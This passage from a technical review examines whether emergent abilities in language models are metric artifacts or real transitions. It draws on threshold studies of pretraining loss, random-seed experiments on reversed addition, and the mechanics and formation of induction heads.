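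Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the LaMDA results in the 2023 "Mirage" paper, where jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks. If so, much of the smooth improvement came from small models becoming less overconfident. But the calculation assumes that the 2023 paper divided each score by the number of options, which they inferred because one value would otherwise be implausibly low.

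Other researchers have found jumps under continuous scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored OpenLLaMA models by log-probability and saw a jump on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), repeated training runs split into two clusters on MMLU even under a continuous loss.

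### A new mechanism or a bend in a smooth curve

Du and colleagues define the score as zero above the threshold and as a function $f(L)$ below it, where $f$ rises as the loss falls. $f$ does not have to jump at the threshold, and in their data the scores rise gradually from chance level.

A smooth curve with no special point could look much the same. Suppose that a model's advantage over guessing doubles whenever the loss falls by 0.1, and that it reaches 20 percentage points at a loss of 1.7. The advantage would be 10 points at 1.8, about 1.3 points at 2.1 and 0.6 points at 2.2. With 14,000 questions, the standard error of a score near chance is about 0.4 points, so the curve would be hard to distinguish from guessing at any loss above 2.2. Earlier researchers had modelled benchmark scores as an exponential function of loss. Snell and colleagues instead fitted a flat line joined to a sloping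 one because that gives the bend a definite location, so the sharp corner in their graphs comes partly from their choice of model.

The threshold falls at a loss of about 2.2 on all four tests, which is the best evidence that it is more than a gradual bend. The tests cover two languages, and two of them require written solutions instead of letters. A broad change in the model at that loss would explain the agreement, but the agreement may be specific to these models. In the OpenLLaMA series, Snell and colleagues put the bend at a loss of 1.81 for MMLU and 1.98 for GSM8K.

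The plateau may also hide changes in opposite directions, as Zhao suggested. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts questions by difficulty. On the easiest MMLU questions, Pythia models did better at 160 million parameters than at 70 million, but worse again at 1 billion. The paper found no such reversal on three multiple-choice tasks where overall performance improves steadily with scale.

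Du and colleagues suggest a link to grokking, though they did not examine the networks' internals. In grokking, a small network's test score rises from chance long after the network has fitted its training examples. A language model might similarly have fitted some patterns completely, such as addition, while still fitting the whole body of text poorly.

### Probability on the wrong options

Even if the loss falls smoothly, accuracy depends on more than the probability of the right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each question tracked training computation at every stage of scoring. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

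On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the available options lowered that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

The link weakens because rescaling brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model answers incorrectly, although the right option still has 0.4. For any probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to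 another, accuracy changes only if one of them has a probability close to that of the right answer.

Fluctuating probabilities on the wrong options let the metric reading explain how a predictable loss can produce an erratic exam score without any new mechanism. They also weaken its earlier claim that continuous scores reveal steady progress. The score that improves most predictably ignores the wrong options, and here, as in the LaMDA results, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. The fluctuations make single questions erratic, but they can't easily explain why scores on a whole exam stay at chance and then start to rise at a particular loss, since that requires thousands of questions to improve together.

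### Learning to answer with a letter

On a lettered multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right answer and match it to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced the name "multiple choice symbol binding" for the matching skill and tested it by reordering the options, since a model that has the skill should pick the same answer in all 24 orders of four options. Codex, which OpenAI had trained on computer code, did well, and worked examples in the prompt helped every model.

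*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that models settle on an option before the prompt asks for an answer, then connect it to its letter close to when they answer. A model could often settle on the right option and still score only 25% if it can't connect that option to its letter.

Models also often learn a fact in one format before they can use it in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model. They asked about each fact in six formats, including multiple choice. If the model stored each fact once, it should have been able to use a fact it knew in one format in any other format that it could already handle for at least a quarter of the facts. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, it could not. Facts that the model first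 produced in its own words transferred better, and generally appeared in the other formats too.

In related models, Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that each supported one fact in one format. In tests on one group of facts, disabling these components lowered performance in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. A general procedure for looking up facts would not split this way, so the models seem to rely on something closer to many narrow rules.

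Practice with the format may account for much of the apparent emergence on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use what they know about common tests when they train models. To compare models fairly, they finetuned each one (trained it further) on the same task data before testing. Emergent behaviour then largely vanished, including some cases that the choice of metric could not explain. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, and older and newer models followed the same scaling law.

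The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test whose prompts resemble MMLU's. On GSM8K, which has no lettered options, they stayed at chance until their loss fell to the same level as on MMLU. Du and colleagues think RACE is easier than MMLU because it supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

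### How finetuning moves the threshold

Snell and colleagues measured the effect of finetuning more closely, using checkpoints from OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described each curve as

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ the score on the plateau, $A$ the slope after it and $E$ the loss at which the score starts to rise. After finetuning on MMLU or GSM8K, the curve kept this shape, but the rise began in weaker models. More finetuning data moved it further.

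They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect on MMLU. Rank-1 LoRA is a very restricted kind of finetuning that changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. It moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning did. Changes to the prompt barely moved the threshold, whether they added five worked examples or a trained prefix that left the weights unchanged.

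Such a small change to the weights can add little knowledge of 57 subjects, so the weaker models probably had much of that knowledge already. Yet the plateau did not disappear. Finetuning on thousands of lettered questions should have removed it at every loss if unfamiliarity with lettered answers were its only cause. Snell and colleagues leave open whether finetuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up an internal change that would have happened later.

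Their results may also explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw emergence largely vanish. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, finetuning on all the data moved the threshold to before the earliest checkpoint. The graph therefore showed no plateau, just as it would if there had never been a threshold.

### How far ahead researchers can predict scores

Because the threshold moves in a regular way, Snell and colleagues could use it for forecasting. They modelled it as $E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where $D$ is the number of finetuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter model alone, which was at or near chance without finetuning, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, their predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the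 larger models began to improve. For MMLU, they predicted a loss of 1.86 and observed 1.81.

An error of 0.1 is large, given that going from 34 to 70 billion parameters in Meta's LLaMA 2 series lowered the loss by only 0.075. The forecasts were also sensitive to the choice of finetuning data. When Snell and colleagues left out the three smallest sets, the error for CoLA rose from 0.06 to 1.5. At best, they could predict the start of improvement on MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, and on the other two tests from models trained with about half.

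Many scores are hard to predict even without a plateau. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple exponential function of the loss. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough. Unpredictable scores are therefore much more common than emergence, and a poor forecast is weak evidence that a new mechanism has formed.

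The shape of the curve also depends on the details of the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two projects that had trained models on some of the same text. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. On CommonsenseQA, one project's scores went up and down while the other's followed a clean scaling law. The projects differed in architecture, prompts and, on some tasks, whether the model chose from a list or filled in a blank, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

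Poorly tuned small models can also obscure how performance changes with scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 and 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure. They found no regular relation between scale and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per scale, but could fit an accurate one with 256. They also cite earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, however they reached that loss. If that holds, bad settings distort a graph of exam scores against model size much more than a graph of scores against loss.

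Better tuning makes the next model's loss easier to forecast, but it doesn't show the loss at which an exam score will rise above chance. Scores are much easier to predict once models have passed that point. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI forecasts of abilities that smaller models already had, which extended to models trained with 1,000 times as much computation. On tests where the available models still scored at chance, Snell and colleagues' own method extended to about four times as much.

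## Adding longer numbers, where the jump depends on the random seed

Developers usually train each size of a language model only once, so a graph of score against size can't show how much of a jump came from luck. In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Some runs learned to add numbers longer than any they had trained on, and others of the same size did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

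The final version of the study, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is titled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Its lead author, Rosie Zhao, is not the Zhao who wrote *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### Addition with the digits reversed

People adding on paper start with the last digit, because each carry affects the digit to its left. A language model normally writes the first digit first, before it has worked out the carries. Zhao and colleagues therefore had their models write each answer backwards. They also labelled every digit with its position, so that 57 + 26 = 83 became something like "a0 5 a1 7 + a0 2 a1 6 > a1 3 a0 8". To write the digit after a label, the model has to find the two earlier digits with the same label, add them and include any carry.

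Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) had used the same format in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, where they explain why the labels help. Adding two digits and a carry is easy to learn, since there are only 200 possible cases. Finding the right two digits to add is harder when the numbers are long. Without labels, models trained on ten-digit numbers often used a neighbouring digit when they added eleven-digit ones.

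Zhou and colleagues then trained ten models on numbers of up to 40 digits, with the same data in the same order but different starting weights. All ten were near-perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On 100-digit numbers, the best scored more than 98%, but scores varied widely. Changing the order of the data also changed the results, and using a model ten times as large did not noticeably reduce the variation. Other kinds of network also depend on the seed. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), seven runs of a recurrent network averaged 98.8% at the trained length. At twice that length they averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

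Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 200 random seeds for each model size, enough to see the whole distribution of results. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers with exact-match scoring. The researchers varied model size in two ways: from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer with six layers, and from 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer.

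At many sizes the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, with few runs in between. The most common score jumped at the size where the high cluster began to contain more runs than the low one, but the mean score rose much more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as a success if it got more than 20% of the sums right. The share of successful runs and their average score also rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

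### One run per size

If a share $P_N$ of the runs at size $N$ succeed, the mean score is

$$\text{mean}_N = P_N\,\mu_{\text{success}} + (1 - P_N)\,\mu_{\text{failure}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average score within that cluster. Suppose that successful runs always score 90% and failures 2%, and that the chance of success rises evenly from 10% to 90% over six sizes:

| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
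|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 42% | 39% | 2% |
| 4 | 58% | 53% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 67% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size will never see a score between 2% and 90%. The graph has a 44% chance of showing a single step from failure to success, which could come after any of the first five sizes. Most of the other possible graphs go up and down, which the researcher might attribute to noise. None of the graphs show the steady rise in the third column.

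Zhao and colleagues found such differences on a second task, in which models count from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, tested on 60, and used 250 seeds per model size. They joined the runs that shared a seed into a curve across sizes, then scored each curve for suddenness with the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used on BIG-Bench. Some seeds gave a sharp jump and others a nearly straight line. But sharing a seed doesn't make the starting weights of two different-sized models meaningfully similar, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

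On the counting task, the mean score also fell before rising again as Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models. It fell because fewer runs succeeded (got at least 50% correct). The average among successful runs rose throughout. This could explain some of the dips in performance that Wei cited against the view that emergence is an artifact of the metric.

### Clusters without a pass mark

Exact-match marking could have created the two clusters by itself. If the errors in a 40-digit answer are independent, an error rate of 5.6% per digit gives a score of 10%, and an error rate of 0.26% gives a score of 90%. If the error rates of different runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 30% and 0.03%, about a quarter of the runs would score below 10% and almost a third above 90%, even though the error rates themselves would not be clustered.

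Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models with a continuous measure, based on the largest single-token loss in each answer:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_{i} L\big(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ the set of test examples and $L$ the loss on token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The formula uses the loss on the worst token because exact match fails if even one token is wrong. If a model gives 39 of the correct digits a probability of 0.99 each and the last one 0.01, the average loss is only about 0.12, but the largest loss is 4.6. If the largest loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so the answer must pass exact match.

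The runs still often formed two clusters under this score, and also when Zhao and colleagues used the worst token's probability instead of its loss. The differences between runs were therefore large before anyone applied a pass mark. If the jump came only from the metric, models of the same size would have similar underlying probabilities, and the pass mark would exaggerate small differences between them.

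But the worst-token loss removes only the pass mark, and one confident mistake still counts as much as forty. Zhou and colleagues found that, apart from two runs that scored close to zero, more than 90% of the errors on 100-digit sums were single-digit mistakes. Many runs that fail exact match may therefore add almost correctly. If their occasional mistakes are confident, an even spread of error rates would produce clusters in the worst-token loss too. The addition results are therefore stronger evidence against an effect of the pass mark than against an effect of length.

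Zhao and colleagues also tested a grammar task with 80 seeds, where length matters much less. The model turns a statement into a question by moving a verb to the front. For "The dog that can't swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler heuristic moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fit all the questions in the training data, so only new kinds of sentence can show which rule a model learned. On those sentences, a model that learned the correct rule scores about 100%, and one that learned the heuristic scores about 0%.

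*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) had found that models generalize stably only once they commit to one rule or the other, and that competition between the rules makes results inconsistent across seeds. Training on more sentences with a clause inside the subject, as in the dog example, pushed models towards the correct rule. In these grammar experiments, the two outcomes correspond to a heuristic and a more general rule, but the addition scores alone can't establish whether the same is true for addition.

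### The smallest model that can learn the task

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the size at which a model can learn a task from the size at which it probably will. To find the first, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of scores at each size and the distribution at the largest size. This distance depends on how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to match the other. For addition, it fell sharply when models with eight heads per layer reached three layers, and when models with six layers reached two heads per layer. They call these points the minimum capacity for the task.

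Below that capacity, every run failed, and the scores formed a single low cluster. At the minimum capacity, a separate cluster of high scores appeared suddenly instead of splitting off gradually from the low one. Successes outnumbered failures only in models above the minimum.

Training only one model at each size can easily mislead a researcher about the smallest size that can learn the task. Suppose that this is the smallest size in the table above. One run at that size would fail 90% of the time. Single runs at the first two sizes would both fail 67% of the time, and single runs at the first three would all fail 39% of the time. The researcher would then conclude that the ability requires a much larger model than it does. Twenty runs at the smallest size would have an 88% chance of including at least one success. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil uses similar repetition within one model, sampling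 until a rare correct answer turns up.

There is less conclusive evidence that the minimum is a sharp boundary. Even if all 200 runs at a size fail, the true chance of success could be about 1%. Layers also come in whole numbers, so there is no model between two layers and three. The counting task is clearer evidence of a real limit, because one-layer models failed at every width tested, even though they were near-perfect at the trained lengths.

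*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) offers a separate explanation for the gradual rise above the minimum, based on a simpler problem. A few switches out of many control a light, flipping any one of those few turns the light on or off, and the network has to learn from examples which switches matter. Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained 50 networks at each combination of width and dataset size, and found that extra width could make up for a smaller dataset. In their account, the neurons in a wide network search in parallel, each starting from random weights, and a few happen to start with weights that let them pick out the relevant switches from little data. If each neuron had a 1% chance of such a start, 10% of networks with 10 neurons would have at least one such neuron, compared with 63% of those with 100 and 95% of those with 300.

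This account doesn't require a threshold in width, even though each network either finds the switches or doesn't. It can't fully explain the results for transformers, because some wider models succeeded less often at counting.

### Between the two readings

Zhao and colleagues agree with the metric reading that something smooth lies behind the jump, but the quantity that changes smoothly is the chance that training succeeds, measured over many runs, rather than the probability of correct tokens in a single series of models. A researcher has to train the same model repeatedly to see this, since a more lenient score would not reveal it.

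The results partly support the view that emergent abilities come from new circuits, because runs of the same size can end up with very different abilities and some sizes seem too small to learn the task. However, smaller models could already learn the mechanism for addition, if there is one, but usually didn't. This undermines a common inference from that view, that a jump in a scaling curve marks the size at which a new mechanism becomes possible.

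Zhao and colleagues compared the models' outputs and losses, not their circuits, so it remains open whether the successful runs have a different circuit. Forty digits is also only slightly more than 35, so a run could succeed without a procedure that works at any length. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on longer numbers rise and fall considerably during training, while accuracy at trained lengths stayed near-perfect. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports the same instability in reversed addition, at lengths that the models had practised only on related tasks. If the runs in the 200-seed experiment fluctuated like this, some would have changed cluster if training had stopped a little earlier. That would fit poorly with the idea that a successful run has permanently learned a general algorithm.

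### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

To test larger models without hundreds of full training runs, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They erased part of what the models had learned by randomizing the weights in the last attention layer and in the output layer, which turns internal values into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. They did this 20 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

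The share of exam questions affected scores much as model size affected addition. With 5% exam questions, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, far below the 25% that guessing would give, because they didn't answer with a valid letter. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one that still failed to produce valid letters and one that scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run beat guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in every run with only 10%.

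Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in the models' loss on the exam. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from a single peak, rejected a single peak with $p < 0.001$. Each exam answer is a single letter, so errors can't compound, which makes this stronger evidence than the addition scores that the jump isn't only an artifact of the metric. The loss on pretraining text, by contrast, had a single peak. Runs that were similarly good at predicting ordinary text could therefore differ greatly on the exam. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining loss get the same exam scores, although small differences in loss within the single peak might still matter.

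The results for the larger model are less consistent. An earlier version of the study reported that this model's scores rose fairly continuously as the share of exam questions went from 0.01% to 0.5%, because some runs answered only some of the questions with a letter. The revised version reports two clusters in accuracy for this model as well.

The models regained mainly the ability to answer in the required format. Their lower layers began the extra training with pretrained weights, which presumably held much of the model's knowledge. The extra training did not restore the original 0.5-billion-parameter model's score of 39.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether knowledge of 57 subjects would appear at random in models trained from scratch.

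### Seeds in full pretraining

Pretraining from scratch looks more stable, at least on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten full training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

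These results are consistent with the addition experiments, which produced two clusters only over a certain range of sizes. On the harder tests, such as ARC Challenge, every PolyPythias model still scored at chance, so none had reached a point where the random seed could make a difference. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that on narrower tasks, such as continuing a repeated pattern, the same models acquire abilities in some runs and not in others.

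For larger models, the evidence on how much the seed matters is indirect. Du and colleagues trained only one model at each of their three main sizes, and all three began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss. If the seed had mattered as much as it did in the addition experiments, those losses would probably have varied more.

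## Induction heads, a general copying rule that forms in a short stretch of training

Researchers have followed both the behaviour and the circuit through training for induction heads, but not for the addition models. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, and they form during a short stretch early in training in language models with at least two layers. The change shows up in continuous measures such as the loss, and in small models, disabling the heads removes the ability that appeared with them. This is some of the best evidence that emergent abilities come from new circuits. But other heads seem to matter more when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Models of almost every size also go through the change, so it can't explain why some abilities appear only in large models.

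### Two heads and one rule

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text, and each layer adds information to it. An attention head adds information from other positions. It compares a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector at every position so far, and gives more weight to positions that match better. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the current vector.

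An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. Suppose that a story contains the invented name "Vorn Takk", that every word is one token, and that the model has read "Vorn Takk smiled because Vorn":

| Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with "comes after Vorn" |
|---|---|---|
| Vorn | nothing | no |
| Takk | comes after Vorn | yes |
| smiled | comes after Takk | no |
| because | comes after smiled | no |
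| Vorn | comes after because | no |

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends almost entirely to the position just before the current one. The vector for "Takk" then represents both the token and the fact that it follows "Vorn". In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Vorn" that matches any key representing "follows Vorn". The only match is at "Takk", so the head copies "Takk" forward and raises its probability as the next token. In general, the circuit completes [A][B] ... [A] with [B].

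The induction head only compares two vectors to check whether they represent the same token, then copies what is at the matching position. Neither head stores the fact that "Takk" follows "Vorn", so the rule works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A table of which token tends to follow which would need about 4.3 billion entries for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and it still wouldn't help with a new name.

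*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't continue from its knowledge of ordinary language. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

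### A sudden change in the loss

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at successive checkpoints, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text in front of it to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the average loss late and early in a passage:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

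A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Early in training, the gap was less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grew to about 0.4, then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads formed in the same period of training. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in the training curve. The loss averages over all kinds of text, so a narrower ability such as arithmetic would barely affect it. None of these measures is scored pass or fail, so exact-match scoring can't have produced the jump.

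It is easier to tell how sudden the change was in small models than in large ones. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, about 50 million tokens apart, and the transition spans dozens of them. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each larger model, with the amount of training roughly doubling from one to the next. The whole transition fits into about one of those gaps, so its shape is unknown.

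The losses on individual words fit the copying rule. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models became much better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Where the evidence is causal

The one-layer models offer a first check on whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning or only form at the same time. A single layer can't hold the circuit, because the second "Vorn" can match "Takk" only after a head in an earlier layer has copied "Vorn" into the position of "Takk". One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss and gained little in-context learning. But they could differ from deeper models in many other ways.

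Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can look for a token's predecessor directly. One-layer models now went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, because changing when one event happened also changed when the other did.

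They also ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had MLP layers, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence that these heads account for most of it was weaker because attention and MLP layers can interact.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so their case for those models rests mainly on correlation and on analogy with the small models. They raise the plausible alternative that the transition marks the point where a model learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be only one of several circuits that form at that point, and large models have room for more of the others.

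Even in a small model, the two-step rule is an incomplete description. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes replacing the attention weights in two-layer models with idealized ones. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the previous-token head. A simple induction pattern recovered only about 65%, and matching on the last two tokens instead of one recovered another 10%.

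### Why the parts arrive together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain why the circuit forms suddenly by studying its parts separately during training. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorize them.

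The models first learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct, so their accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time. It then rose rapidly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the cause with a toy model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right answer. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a target of 1, the loss and the rate at which training changes $a$ are

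$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

While $b$ and $c$ are small, increasing $a$ barely reduces the loss, so $a$ changes slowly, and the same holds for the other two. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 8 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss drops only from 0.50 to 0.38. They take just 1.4 more units to reach 0.9, when the loss is 0.04. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, $a$ improves fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau.

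To test whether real circuits work this way, the researchers supplied parts of the finished computation throughout training and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. They found three parts that have to combine: copying information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. With the first two supplied, the loss fell smoothly from the start. With only the first supplied, the loss still dropped suddenly, but after about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training on more classes of characters slowed the learning of the matching part, and training on more labels slowed the learning of the part that copies to the output.

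Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to label one of the items again. If its inputs have dimension $D$, the network has $28D^2$ weights, which is more than 100,000 when $D = 64$. They proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of the model.

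In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 became large. The first makes each label's position attend to the item before it, the second makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and the third passes that label to the output. These correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the induction head formed in much the same way, and slightly faster.

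They also proved that the three parts develop in a fixed order, and that the total time grows with the square of $N$, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long when $N$ is large. Before training, each head averages over the context. The correct label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, which is enough for the output step to develop first. The matching step takes up most of the total time because it depends on a signal that both layers dilute, so its gradient is only about $1/N^2$. Once the matching works, the gradient on the first layer's attention becomes strong, and this last part forms quickly.

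The proof makes strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, and every training step uses the whole data distribution. For the timing result, only the three parameters can change, and the query always refers to the last pair. The square law probably doesn't hold in every setting. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) of a simplified regression task, in which the plateau grows only with the square root of the sequence length.

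On both accounts, an induction circuit partly develops before the loss drops. Its parts improve gradually, but the drop is sudden because each part is of little use without the others. A sudden gain in ability therefore doesn't require a sudden change in any part of the mechanism.

### How far the rule generalizes

Singh and colleagues tested their trained models on characters from 100 unfamiliar classes and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training. The models did well on both, which they could not have done by memorizing training sequences. By this test, the circuit is a general algorithm for copying. It is only a heuristic for predicting ordinary text, because what followed a word last time often doesn't follow it again, as the mistake over "Mrs Potter" shows.

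Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same heads could do more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the corresponding words in a translation between English, French and German. Given lines that combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also met the definition based on random tokens. But a few chosen examples can't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

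Later work suggests that other heads matter more for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads in the model GPT-J whose outputs represent the task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these outputs, combined into a "function vector", to a model's internal values can make it carry out the task without useful examples. Some of these heads did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

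In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because the two kinds overlap in behaviour, they removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size.

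Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the use of different measures. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the losses at tokens 50 and 500, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Predicting better late in a passage is therefore a different ability from learning a task from examples, and the two depend largely on different heads.

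Ablation can also miss a head's contribution when other heads can make up for its loss. In one of Singh and colleagues' networks, accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest induction head, and about the same with that head removed and all the others kept. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads at once, so this is a smaller problem for their result.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, which follow a simple copying rule, may still help the more abstract function-vector heads to form. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, though some never had, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. To test whether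 induction heads help, researchers would have to suppress them during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

### Whether emergent abilities are in-context learning

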